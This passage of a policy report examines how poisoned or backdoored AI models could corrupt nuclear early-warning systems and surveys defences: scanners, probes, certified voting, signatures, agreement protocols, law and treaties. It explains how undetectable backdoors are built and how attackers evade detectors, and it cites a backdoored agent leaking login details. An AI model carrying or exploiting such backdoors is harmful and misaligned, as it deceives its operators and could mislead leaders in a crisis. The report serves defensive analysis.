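Both methods fail if the poisoned data does not form a separate group. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can make the groups harder to tell apart by adding some images that carry the trigger but have the correct label. The methods can also fail because there is no clean group to compare with, as when Scharf and colleagues altered the background of every radar image. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can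 pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Scanning the finished model

A government that buys a model often cannot see the training data, so it has to examine the model itself. The largest public test of methods for doing this was TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Its organisers planted backdoors in some models, left others clean, and asked competing teams to tell them apart. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting backdoors.

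Weight analysis checks the model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, but it works best when the model is small and the tester has other clean and poisoned models for comparison. Trigger reconstruction searches for a small change to the input that pushes the model towards the same answer whatever else the input contains. For example, if adding a particular blip to almost any missile track made a filter label the track "not missile", the blip would probably be a trigger. This method needs far more computing power and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. It works less well when a model has several triggers for the same answer or when the trigger looks like normal data.

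Reese and colleagues score each detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. In 17 rounds of the competition, the scores for trigger reconstruction ranged from 0.61 to 1.00.

Some of the perfect scores came from a 2024 round on language models. The organisers then tried that round's four best detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95 per cent of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing. In a similar test on smaller question-answering models, the scores hardly fell. An attacker with many chances might accept an unreliable backdoor if it was harder to detect, but someone hoping to hide a single missile attack would want one that worked nearly every time, which is the kind these detectors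 find best.

False alarms persisted throughout the programme. Detectors also tended to overfit, picking up quirks of the models they were trained on. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* gives an example from November 2026. Its weight-based detector wrongly flagged two of six clean language models, because those two had been trained in smaller steps than the clean models used to set the threshold. The original false-alarm rate was therefore accurate only for models trained in one way. After the researchers rescaled the weight changes, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test.

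Newer scanners for language models do not need such a comparison set. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents one developed at Microsoft, which relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally open a conversation, which can lead the model to reproduce pieces of its training data, including the trigger. It then picks out recurring phrases and tests each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less varied. Fragments of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, so the scanner does not have to recover the whole phrase.

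According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

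Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using its backdoor scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's weights, and it works less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure computer code. A false readiness assessment would be closer to this kind of output than to a fixed phrase. The scanner also does not check the documents a model retrieves, so it would miss retrieval poisoning.

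Triggers based on meaning are harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with the harmful behaviour and tried to work out such triggers from the model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A backdoor that responded to any report of a nuclear crisis would have this kind of trigger, so a scanner would have no odd phrase to find.

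### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Better scanners cannot solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can plant certain backdoors that no efficient test will find. An efficient test is one whose running time stays manageable as the model grows, which in practice means any test a defender could run on a large model. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve, and modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions.

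| What the tester can see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Any classifier | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| The weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine units | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |
| The weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common and simpler type | Finding a faint pattern hidden in random data (sparse PCA) is hard |

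The first result uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a routine to the model that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. A tester without the key would have practically no chance of finding a valid signature by trying inputs. The backdoor can also survive further training. But a tester who could read the model's internal structure might notice the routine, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it.

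For the second result, the classifier gives one of two answers, depending on whether this sum is positive or negative:

Σ w<sub>i</sub> · cos(2π(g<sub>i</sub> · x + b<sub>i</sub>))

Here x is the input. The trainer draws the numbers g<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> at random before training, which then adjusts the weights w<sub>i</sub>. A dishonest trainer instead uses a secret list of numbers, s, to pick lists g<sub>i</sub> that look random but make the product g<sub>i</sub> · s always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to any input therefore shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. This reverses the sign of the whole sum, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

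A tester would have to solve the lattice problem to tell these lists from truly random ones. Spectral signatures would fail for the same reason. The dishonest trainer can use the correct data and procedure, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers.

The second and third results do not cover deep networks or large language models. Developers usually start with random weights and then adjust all of them, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these hidden backdoors would survive that. None of the proofs cover an attacker who can only corrupt data, and Goldwasser and colleagues think such an attacker would probably leave detectable traces. The theorem therefore gives much more reason to worry about a dishonest contractor who trains a model for the government than about a stranger who posts false documents online.

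*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) covers attacks in which the rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels on the examples. It proves that the attacker can plant only a rule that the model can learn from those labels, and that a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters agreed with the proof.

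But Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It also assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger. Those might come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from an investigation after an attack, but a nuclear command could not safely wait for an attack to get them.

### Watching the model in use

Once a model is in service, operators can compare its live sources with each other, as the residual test does for missile counts, but forgeries that agree with each other will still pass.

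Software can also scan each input for triggers. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) reports a test of several scanners on 100 ordinary prompts and, for each type of trigger, 100 versions of those prompts with the trigger added. One scanner, designed to detect gibberish, caught 70 per cent of the prompts in which the trigger was a letter replaced by a lookalike character, and raised no false alarms. When the trigger was an ordinary word, all the scanners missed nearly every prompt that contained it.

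Looking inside the model works better. A linear probe compares the model's average internal activity when a backdoor is active with the average when it is not, and checks which average the activity from a new input is closer to. Reese and colleagues built probes for backdoors in 40 language models. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the probes scored 0.935 on average, on the same scale as the model scanners. The score was 0.998 when the model had learned to give the attacker's output straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when the output could come anywhere later.

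These probes needed examples of the trigger, which a defender would not normally have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports scores above 0.99 for probes on other backdoored models, including some probes built from general contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger. So a defender may be able to detect an active backdoor without knowing what triggered it.

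Detecting a trigger may not show how to switch off the behavior it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that changed from English to French or German after a trigger. Patterns in the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those patterns did not necessarily control the change of language.

Anthropic's interpretability team studies the inner workings of AI models. In the team's December update, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that monitoring internal activity has become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Tools that translate this activity into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

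Even a perfect monitor of this kind would miss a forged report, because the model that receives it is working normally. It might also miss a model that has learned from false labels to identify mobile launchers as lorries.

Another option is to check what the model does. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that behaved normally until the system date was in 2026, and then also sent login details to an outsider. Software that inspects each action can catch this even if nobody knows the trigger, because the agent has no good reason to send the details. A false readiness assessment is harder to catch, because writing assessments is the model's job. If it writes that six launchers have left their garrison, only evidence about the launchers can show that this is wrong.

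### How many false flags a good detector raises

When poison is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false flags, just as a single missile alarm in peacetime is probably false.

Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of poisoned maintenance records and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. The table shows what happens when it checks 100,000 records:

| Poisoned records | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
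|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

Researchers usually test detectors on collections where the share of poisoned items is at least as large as in the top row. A real defender is more likely to face a small share, like those near the bottom of the table.

Published detectors can be less accurate than this one. *TokenScanner* (2026) describes a scanner for small downloadable add-ons that change what an image generator can draw. It detected 96.55 per cent of the backdoored add-ons and wrongly flagged 10.95 per cent of the clean ones. If an agency used a scanner with those rates on 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored, it would probably find nine or all ten. It would also flag about 108 clean models, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged models would be backdoored.

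How much this matters depends on the consequences of a false positive. A company that trains on public text can delete a million harmless pages along with a few hundred poisoned ones with little loss. Investigating 108 clean models would take experts a lot of time. If a live warning were wrongly flagged as corrupted, officers could dismiss a real attack.

Retesting the flagged records with a second detector of the same quality, whose errors were unrelated to the first's, would cut the 999 false flags in the third row to about 10 and keep 98 of the 99 correct ones. The gain would be much smaller if both detectors looked for the same kind of oddity.

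### Testing for an attack that has never happened

There are no known attacks on nuclear warning models, so nobody can measure how well a detector would find one. Defenders have to test detectors on backdoors they plant themselves, and the overfitting in TrojAI suggests that a detector tuned to those backdoors could miss an unfamiliar one.

False alarm rates are also difficult to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a scanner wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of clean models, a tester would need to run it on about 300 clean models with no false alarms. A nuclear command is unlikely to have 300 separately trained track filters. It could train more for the test, but as the scanner with the two false alarms shows, the result might hold only for models trained the same way.

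Secrecy makes detection harder because outside researchers cannot test their detectors on classified models or data. Reese and colleagues also found that moving a method from one kind of AI to another took substantial work. A company that owns a commercial language model may not share its weights. It could run the scan itself, but the government would then have to take the company's word for the result.

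A detector that looks for unusual inputs might also reject data from a real nuclear attack as suspect, because it would be the most unusual data a warning system had ever received. In one TrojAI project, software compared a model's internal activity for each new image with that for clean reference images, and rejected images that seemed to contain a trigger. It was right about 90 per cent of images with 300 references and 81 per cent with one. A missile-warning system has plenty of references for quiet days but none for a large attack, and simulated attacks could only partly make up for that lack.

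Most of the methods are too slow to use during a crisis. Reconstructing a trigger or retraining a model on cleaned data would take far longer than the roughly three minutes NORAD officers have for their first assessment. A probe or an input scanner could flag a problem within seconds, but the officers would still have to decide whether to believe the flag. Their best option would probably be to check the separate sensors, which took officers about six minutes in 1979.

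### Sabotage or fault?

A flaw found by a detector does not prove that anyone tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural trojans", shortcuts learned from accidental patterns in the data. For example, a model that has nearly always seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass to identify them. An opponent could exploit such a flaw as if it were a planted backdoor. Microsoft also warns that harmless failures in development can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

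If testers find that a track filter ignores launches from one region, someone may have mislabelled those launches, or the training data may have contained too few of them. Investigators could check whether the wrong labels all came from one account or appeared on the same day, and could retrain the model without the suspect records to see whether the problem disappears. An arbitrary trigger, such as a meaningless string of characters, would point to sabotage much more strongly than a dependence on snow or cloud, so a careful attacker would choose a trigger that looks natural.

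This work could take weeks, and it might not identify the culprit. Hershkovitz describes forensic attribution of data poisoning as immature and costly.

Without such evidence, people rely on what they already believe. Suppose 1 model in 20 has a natural flaw serious enough for a scanner to flag, and in peacetime an opponent has sabotaged 1 in 1,000. If the scanner detects both equally well, a flag is 50 times more likely to indicate a natural flaw than sabotage. In a crisis, officials who think the opponent may have sabotaged 1 model in 20 would consider the two explanations equally likely, although the scanner's evidence would be the same.

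Officers can sometimes reject a false warning without knowing its cause, as they did in June 1980 before engineers had traced the faulty chip. A president could likewise decline to launch without knowing whether the cause was sabotage. But a government would need to know the cause before accusing an opponent or putting its forces on alert in response. The 1980 fault recurred, and in the middle of a crisis a government could easily have mistaken the recurrence for a deliberate attack.

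## Which technical and organisational measures limit the damage?

No test reliably finds a careful attacker's work, so a nuclear command has to plan for corruption that nobody has noticed. The most useful measures are those that still work in that situation. This table ranks the main ones, starting with those that guarantee the most:

| Measure | What still holds if nobody notices the corruption | What it does not protect against |
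|---|---|---|
| A warning path without learned models | Officers see sensor data that no poisoned model has changed | False sensor readings and faults in older software |
| Time to wait for more evidence | Leaders can find out whether an attack is real before they respond | Loss of the silos in a real attack |
| Many models, trained on separate data, that vote | A limited number of false training examples cannot change the answer | Forged reports, and flaws that all the models share |
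| Agreement rules for command centres | Honest centres reach the same conclusion even if a few others lie | A falsehood that the honest centres believe |
| Digital signatures | Nobody has changed a report since the sender signed it | A sender who lies or is mistaken |
| Records of where data came from, and trusted backups | Nothing until someone finds the problem, but repairs are then faster | Decisions that leaders have already made |
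| Red-team tests and operator training | Nothing certain, though mistakes become less likely | Attacks that the testers did not think of |

### Warning that bypasses AI

A government can keep one path that carries satellite and radar data to officers through rule-based software, separately from any AI that filters or combines the same data, so that a poisoned model cannot distort what arrives by that path. American early warning still relies mainly on rule-based software, so the United States would mostly need to keep its existing path when it adds AI. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) recommends that warning systems remain able to work without AI. Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, would keep AI out of critical nuclear command functions altogether.

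The two paths have to stay separate until they reach the people who use them. If both fed the same display software, an intruder could corrupt them together, as exercise data misled several command centres at once in 1979.

Officers also need a rule for when the paths disagree. They can treat an attack reported only by the AI as unconfirmed, but if only the older path reports one, the AI may have filtered out real missiles. A government could let a learned filter mark tracks as doubtful but not delete them. Officers would then have more clutter to look at, but a poisoned filter could not hide an attack completely.

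This protects only tactical warning. The nearest equivalent for status reports is physical inspection. Suppose false records show 40 broken missiles as ready in a force of 400. Inspectors who check 20 missiles at random have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. With only four false records the chance falls to 19 per cent, but an error of four missiles in 400 matters much less. Inspection works however the attacker falsified the records, provided the attacker cannot find out which missiles the inspectors will choose. Inspections are slow, so they have to happen before a crisis.

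Waiting protects against false alarms from any source, though in a real attack the country could lose its silos. Higgins argues that AI should give leaders more time rather than speed up their decisions. If AI saved two minutes in assessing a track, a mistaken launch would become less likely if officers used the time to telephone a radar site, but not if planners used it to bring the president's decision forward.

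### Signatures and records of origin

To sign a report, a sender's computer uses a secret key to calculate a code from the exact contents. The recipient checks the code with a matching public key. If both senders in the missile base example sign their reports, an attacker who alters the numbers on the way cannot produce valid codes without stealing both senders' keys or taking control of both their computers.

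A signature proves only that someone with the key signed the message, not that the message is true. A technician can sign a record of a repair that never happened, and a satellite can sign an authentic image of decoys. Signatures on old reports also stay valid, so an attacker could resend last month's count, much as Stuxnet replayed normal sensor readings. To prevent this, senders have to include the date and a serial number in what they sign.

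The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends signing the original data and having anyone who later changes it sign the new version. The data's history should go in a ledger that lets people add entries but not erase them. Developers should verify the database before each training run and stop if the check fails. The agencies accept that credentials attached to content do not show whether it is true.

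They also advise buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a supplier that had unknowingly collected 250 poisoned documents could still provide it honestly.

Later research has weakened the case for another of the recommendations, diluting a small amount of poison with clean data. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that this may not stop a backdoor, and experiments by Clarke and colleagues suggest that it could even strengthen one. The agencies also suggest that gradual changes in data are more likely to be natural and abrupt ones more likely to be sabotage. This is a reasonable first guess, but if an attacker lowered a missile count by one a week, the sabotage could be mistaken for natural change.

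The ledger is most useful after someone discovers a problem. If investigators learn that someone stole a technician's account, they can use the ledger to remove only that account's entries, rather than going back to the last data they trusted, as players in the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise wanted to do. They can also identify every model trained on those entries. They also need data and model backups that the intruder could not reach, preferably offline ones.

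### Letting separately trained models vote

Developers can limit the effect of poisoned data without finding it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate shares and trains one model on each. A fixed calculation on each example's contents assigns it to a share, so adding one example does not move the others. All the models then classify each new input, and the system uses the most common answer.

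Suppose 100 models vote 80 to 20 that a base's activity is routine. Each false example goes into only one share, so it can change at most one vote. Twenty-nine false examples could at worst make the result 51 to 49, and a thirtieth could produce a tie. More generally, if the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result is safe against this many added or removed examples:

(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2, rounded down

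Researchers call this a certified defence because the limit is proven to hold for any attack of that size. If the training data already contains up to 29 false examples, the models would have reached the same result without them.

The guarantee applies to one input at a time. A 55 to 45 vote withstands only four added false examples. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one share and may put the new version in another. An 80 to 20 vote therefore withstands 14 altered examples.

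The cost is accuracy, because each model learns from much less data. Levine and Feizi report these results for three standard collections of images:

| Images | Number of models | Accuracy without an attack | Added or removed examples withstood for at least half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
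| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| Everyday objects and animals | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Everyday objects and animals | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

A vote can never withstand more false examples than half the number of models, so using more models raises this limit. But each model then has less training data, and models trained on very little data make more mistakes and disagree more often. In traffic sign recognition, doubling the number of models reduced both the accuracy and the number of false examples the vote was guaranteed to withstand.

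Splitting the training data among many models reduces accuracy much less if only the labels might be false. Every model can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels in its own share. On images of everyday objects and animals, 1,000 models together reached 89.02 per cent accuracy and, for at least half of the test images, withstood 392 false training labels. This method would suit a government that trusted its satellite images but not everyone who labelled them.

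Later researchers have improved the guarantees. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading answers. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false labels it takes to change each model's vote, whereas the original method assumes that one is enough. For example, if ten models vote 8 to 2, an attacker must change three votes to force a tie, so the original method certifies the result against two false labels. If each of the eight models would need at least 40 false labels to change its vote, the attacker would need at least 120, so the result is safe against 119.

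On the data set of objects and animals, this method used ten models and certified predictions against up to 26.5 per cent more false labels than the older method did with 1,000 models. The exact calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks, so it does not transfer directly to the models a military would use.

A low guarantee does not mean that an attack would succeed. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) reports that a vote among 1,200 models classifying handwritten digits had no certified accuracy against 600 false examples, the theoretical ceiling for such a guarantee. Yet a real attack with three times as many lowered an ordinary network's accuracy only from over 99 per cent to about 90. That attack aimed to cause errors in general, however, and backdoors have worked almost every time with a similar share of the data.

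Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied the same idea to language models. They divided 50,000 examples among 500 copies of a small model and fine-tuned each copy to choose the right software tool for a request. In the median case, an attacker would need to corrupt at least 249 examples to make the group choose a particular wrong tool. The group chose correctly 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning.

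The guarantee is much weaker for free text. In a separate test with 20 models, the best voting method could guarantee that, on average, about the first eight word fragments of an answer would stay the same with one poisoned example, and fewer than two with nine. A readiness summary is far longer. Voting still helped in practice. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 per cent of the data with a known attack, the attack succeeded up to 48.9 per cent of the time against a single model but less than 6 per cent of the time against the group.

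Certified voting would probably work least well where it matters most for nuclear warning, because there are so few real examples to train on. If developers had only ten observations of launch preparations and divided them among 100 models, at least 90 models would train on none. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) describes a similar problem with models that classify items partly by the links between them. When both labels and links were scarce and might be poisoned, the researchers could divide the data into only about ten shares, and could guarantee almost nothing against even one false label or link.

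Voting also does not protect against a forged report, because all 100 models receive the same false information and may all agree on the wrong answer.

### Agreement when some participants lie

Command centres that exchange reports face a related problem if an intruder controls one of them. Suppose centre A tells centres B and C whether its sensors have detected an attack. B hears "attack" from A, but C claims that A said "no attack". B cannot tell whether A told them different things or C is lying, because it receives the same messages in both cases.

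Adding a fourth centre, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell each other what A said, and each accepts the majority version. If A reports an attack and C lies about it, B still has "attack" from both A and D. If A lies by telling B and C "attack" but D "no attack", B, C and D each end up with two reports of an attack and one of no attack, so they reach the same conclusion.

In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that, without signed messages, withstanding f liars takes at least 3f + 1 participants, or four for one liar and seven for two. With signatures, three participants (A, B and C) are enough to withstand one liar, because C cannot forge a message from A. If A signs two contradictory messages, B and C can compare them and discover the lie.

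These rules stop an intruder from giving different centres different pictures, which could otherwise lead one commander to raise an alert while another stood down. They don't ensure that the picture the centres agree on is true. When A lied to the other three, they all concluded that there was an attack, whether or not there was one.

The proof also assumes that no more than f participants are faulty. If four centres use the same supplier's model, one backdoor may make them all give the same wrong answer, so the group may not withstand even one successful attack. Copies with a common origin add little protection, just as a shared failure made the second alarm nearly worthless in the two-alarm calculation.

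A shared origin can be hard to see. Higgins suggests using several algorithms trained on different data, which helps only if the data comes from different sources. Two data sets from one corrupted simulator would contain the same error. Ghitu and Wicker's 500 models were fine-tuned on separate data but all started as copies of one pretrained model, so a backdoor in the original could have affected every vote. The NSA and its partners suggest trusting a captioned web image only if it appears on many websites, but the Pravda network publishes the same material on many websites. A ledger of where data came from would help buyers find such overlaps before they counted two models as independent.

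### Tests, training and fail-safe reviews

Red-team tests, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, show how people and software fail together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes tests that simulate known attacks on nuclear command systems. Operators should take part under realistic conditions, such as fatigue, distraction or pressure. Such tests would provide some of the evidence missing from wargames in which nobody secretly falsified the warning data.

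Passing such a test is weak evidence of safety, because hidden behaviours survived red-teaming in research cited by Rosen and Anderson-Samways. They also recommend teaching operators, commanders and technical staff how AI systems fail. Practice with deliberately false outputs would probably help more than a lecture, since people tend to rely too much on machines they have rarely seen fail. The exercise data would have to stay off the live warning system, unlike in 1979.

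A fail-safe review looks at the whole nuclear enterprise. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review of how to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. It also considers "a human in the loop" an insufficient safeguard if that person relies on AI assessments. A useful review would therefore trace the information in a nuclear briefing back to its sources, including conventional intelligence tools that nobody classifies as nuclear. This could show where a single corrupted system would mislead everyone, although it would not detect poisoned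 data directly.

### What American law and policy require

The main nuclear provision is Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, US policy is that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section lists three: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

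The section sets no tests or deadlines and does not require a warning path without AI. Its rule on human action applies after the president decides, so officers could follow it exactly even if a poisoned model had already misled the president. The Federation of American Scientists likewise argues that keeping a person in the loop does not solve other problems, including excessive trust in machines.

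The defence act for 2026 deals with military AI more generally. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that Section 1533 sets up a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The Institute for Law & AI also lists physical and cybersecurity requirements for buying AI systems among the act's important provisions. According to Lawfare, Section 6601 directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by other states.

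The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover decision-support software, which analyses intelligence or recommends actions. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to this software. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 orders a rewrite of the directive, which gives the Pentagon an opportunity to do so.

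That memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the new memorandum's aims as faster adoption of AI and assurance that systems in service are robust, steerable and controllable. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as putting fast adoption ahead of cautious governance. Faster adoption could conflict with assurance, since auditing a training set or certifying a model takes time.

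Congress may add firmer rules. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang reports that it would also require manual fail-safes for the autonomous weapons and military AI it covers, testing against adversaries who adapt, and a record of failures and near misses. The draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, and the House committee's version was less specific. On 8 December, the annual defence act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill. It included a pilot programme for automated tools to manage the data security of AI systems.

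The record of near misses might do more than the launch ban to limit the damage from false information, because officials could learn from cases in which corrupted data caused no harm.

### Do more checks make the system less safe?

More checks could delay the response to a real attack, by an amount that depends on the check. Verifying a signature takes a fraction of a second. Ghitu and Wicker's 500 models took 150 seconds to answer when run one after another on a single processor, which would use up most of the three minutes NORAD has for its first assessment. Running them in parallel would cut this to about 0.3 seconds but require much more hardware. Checks by people are slower; in 1979, officers needed six minutes. Such delays matter mainly to a government that plans to launch its land-based missiles under attack.

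Checks can also reject genuine warnings. An expired certificate, for example, could block a report of a real attack. If a message must pass five independent checks, each of which wrongly rejects 1 per cent of genuine messages, about 5 per cent of genuine messages will be rejected. Saltini notes that making an AI model more resilient often reduces its performance, and that fixing one weakness can make another worse.

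The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that backups can make dangerous systems less safe. The backups may share a hidden fault, each team may assume that another has done the check, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. These are good reasons to prefer two independent warning paths to ten overlapping ones, and to make a named officer responsible for each check.

A government that keeps its older warning software also keeps that software's faults. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all happened without learned models, and AI might have helped officers recognise a failing chip sooner. Rather than reject AI entirely and lose that benefit, a government could run it alongside the older software to look for faults, without letting it suppress a warning or confirm one by itself.

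How a system handles a failed signature check should depend on the type of message. It should still pass a warning to officers, marked as unverified, because they can compare it with data from other sensors. It should block a launch order, because a commander can resend a valid order but nobody can recall a launched missile.

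## What could treaties and other agreements do?

If false data led a government to launch nuclear weapons by mistake, it would probably aim them at its rival, which can protect only its own warning system from such data. Nuclear rivals therefore have some interest in keeping false alarms out of each other's systems. The United States and the Soviet Union acted on that interest from 1963, when they set up a direct communications link after the Cuban missile crisis. Some of their later agreements cover tampering with warning systems. Newer international texts on AI mostly deal with whether a person makes the final decision, rather than with tampering.

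### Rules that already exist

The closest existing rule is Article 3 of the agreement on accidental nuclear war that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971. Each country must notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities", when the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The article does not specify any technology, so it would probably cover a poisoned track filter in a warning centre, but probably not false maintenance records or a corrupted intelligence tool.

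Article 3 does not prohibit interference. It obliges the victim to report it, and lets the victim judge whether it is serious enough to report. Other agreements between the two countries add further pieces:

| Agreement | What it requires | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 agreement on accidental war, Article 3 | Immediate notice of interference with missile warning systems | No expiry date and no known withdrawal |
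| 1988 agreement on launch notifications | At least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range land-based or submarine missile | No expiry date; Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending notices |
| 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities | In peacetime, no interference with command networks that could injure the other side's personnel or damage its equipment | No expiry date and no known withdrawal |
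| Bans on interfering with "national technical means of verification", mainly satellites | Leaving the other side's verification systems alone | The New START ban has lapsed; the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty has a narrower one |
| New START's exchanges of force data | Twice-yearly figures on missiles, launchers and bombers, plus notices of changes and inspections | Stopped in 2023; the legal duty ended in February 2026 |

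Launch notifications help officers recognise a harmless launch if the notice reaches them. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators thought might be a submarine-launched missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin.

A notice also lets the other side test its own software. If Russia announces a missile test from a certain area on a certain day, American officers can check whether a learned filter reports the missile. This would expose a filter that removed all tracks from that area, but not one with a backdoor that needed an unusual trigger.

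New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, did more than the other treaties to keep each side accurately informed about the other. It gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States then stopped sending its own data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) warns that both countries could now increase their arsenals for the first time in decades.

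When the treaty expired, so did its ban on interfering with verification satellites. The surviving ban, in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, protects only the means of checking that treaty's limit on underground nuclear tests. Even the broader ban protected systems for verifying a treaty, not for warning of attack. It might have covered an infrared satellite that watches missile tests, but it was much less clear whether it covered the software that interprets the satellite's signals.

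### What pledges of human control leave out

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A president who ordered a launch because of a poisoned model's false warning would still have kept that pledge, since a person made the decision.

France and Britain have made a broader promise of human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The United States used similar language in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The word "informing" extends the promise to the work that comes before the decision. But an analyst who reads a false AI summary and passes it on still counts as involved, so the promise can be kept even when the information is false.

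The pledges also do not stop a country from using AI to interpret its data. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help analyse and interpret large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association. Using AI this way is consistent with a promise that the president will decide.

The pledges rule out a machine that launches by itself. If an opponent believes them, they could also ease its fear of facing an automated launch system, which worried participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop. But outsiders cannot inspect the software in a command bunker, so they have to take the pledges on trust.

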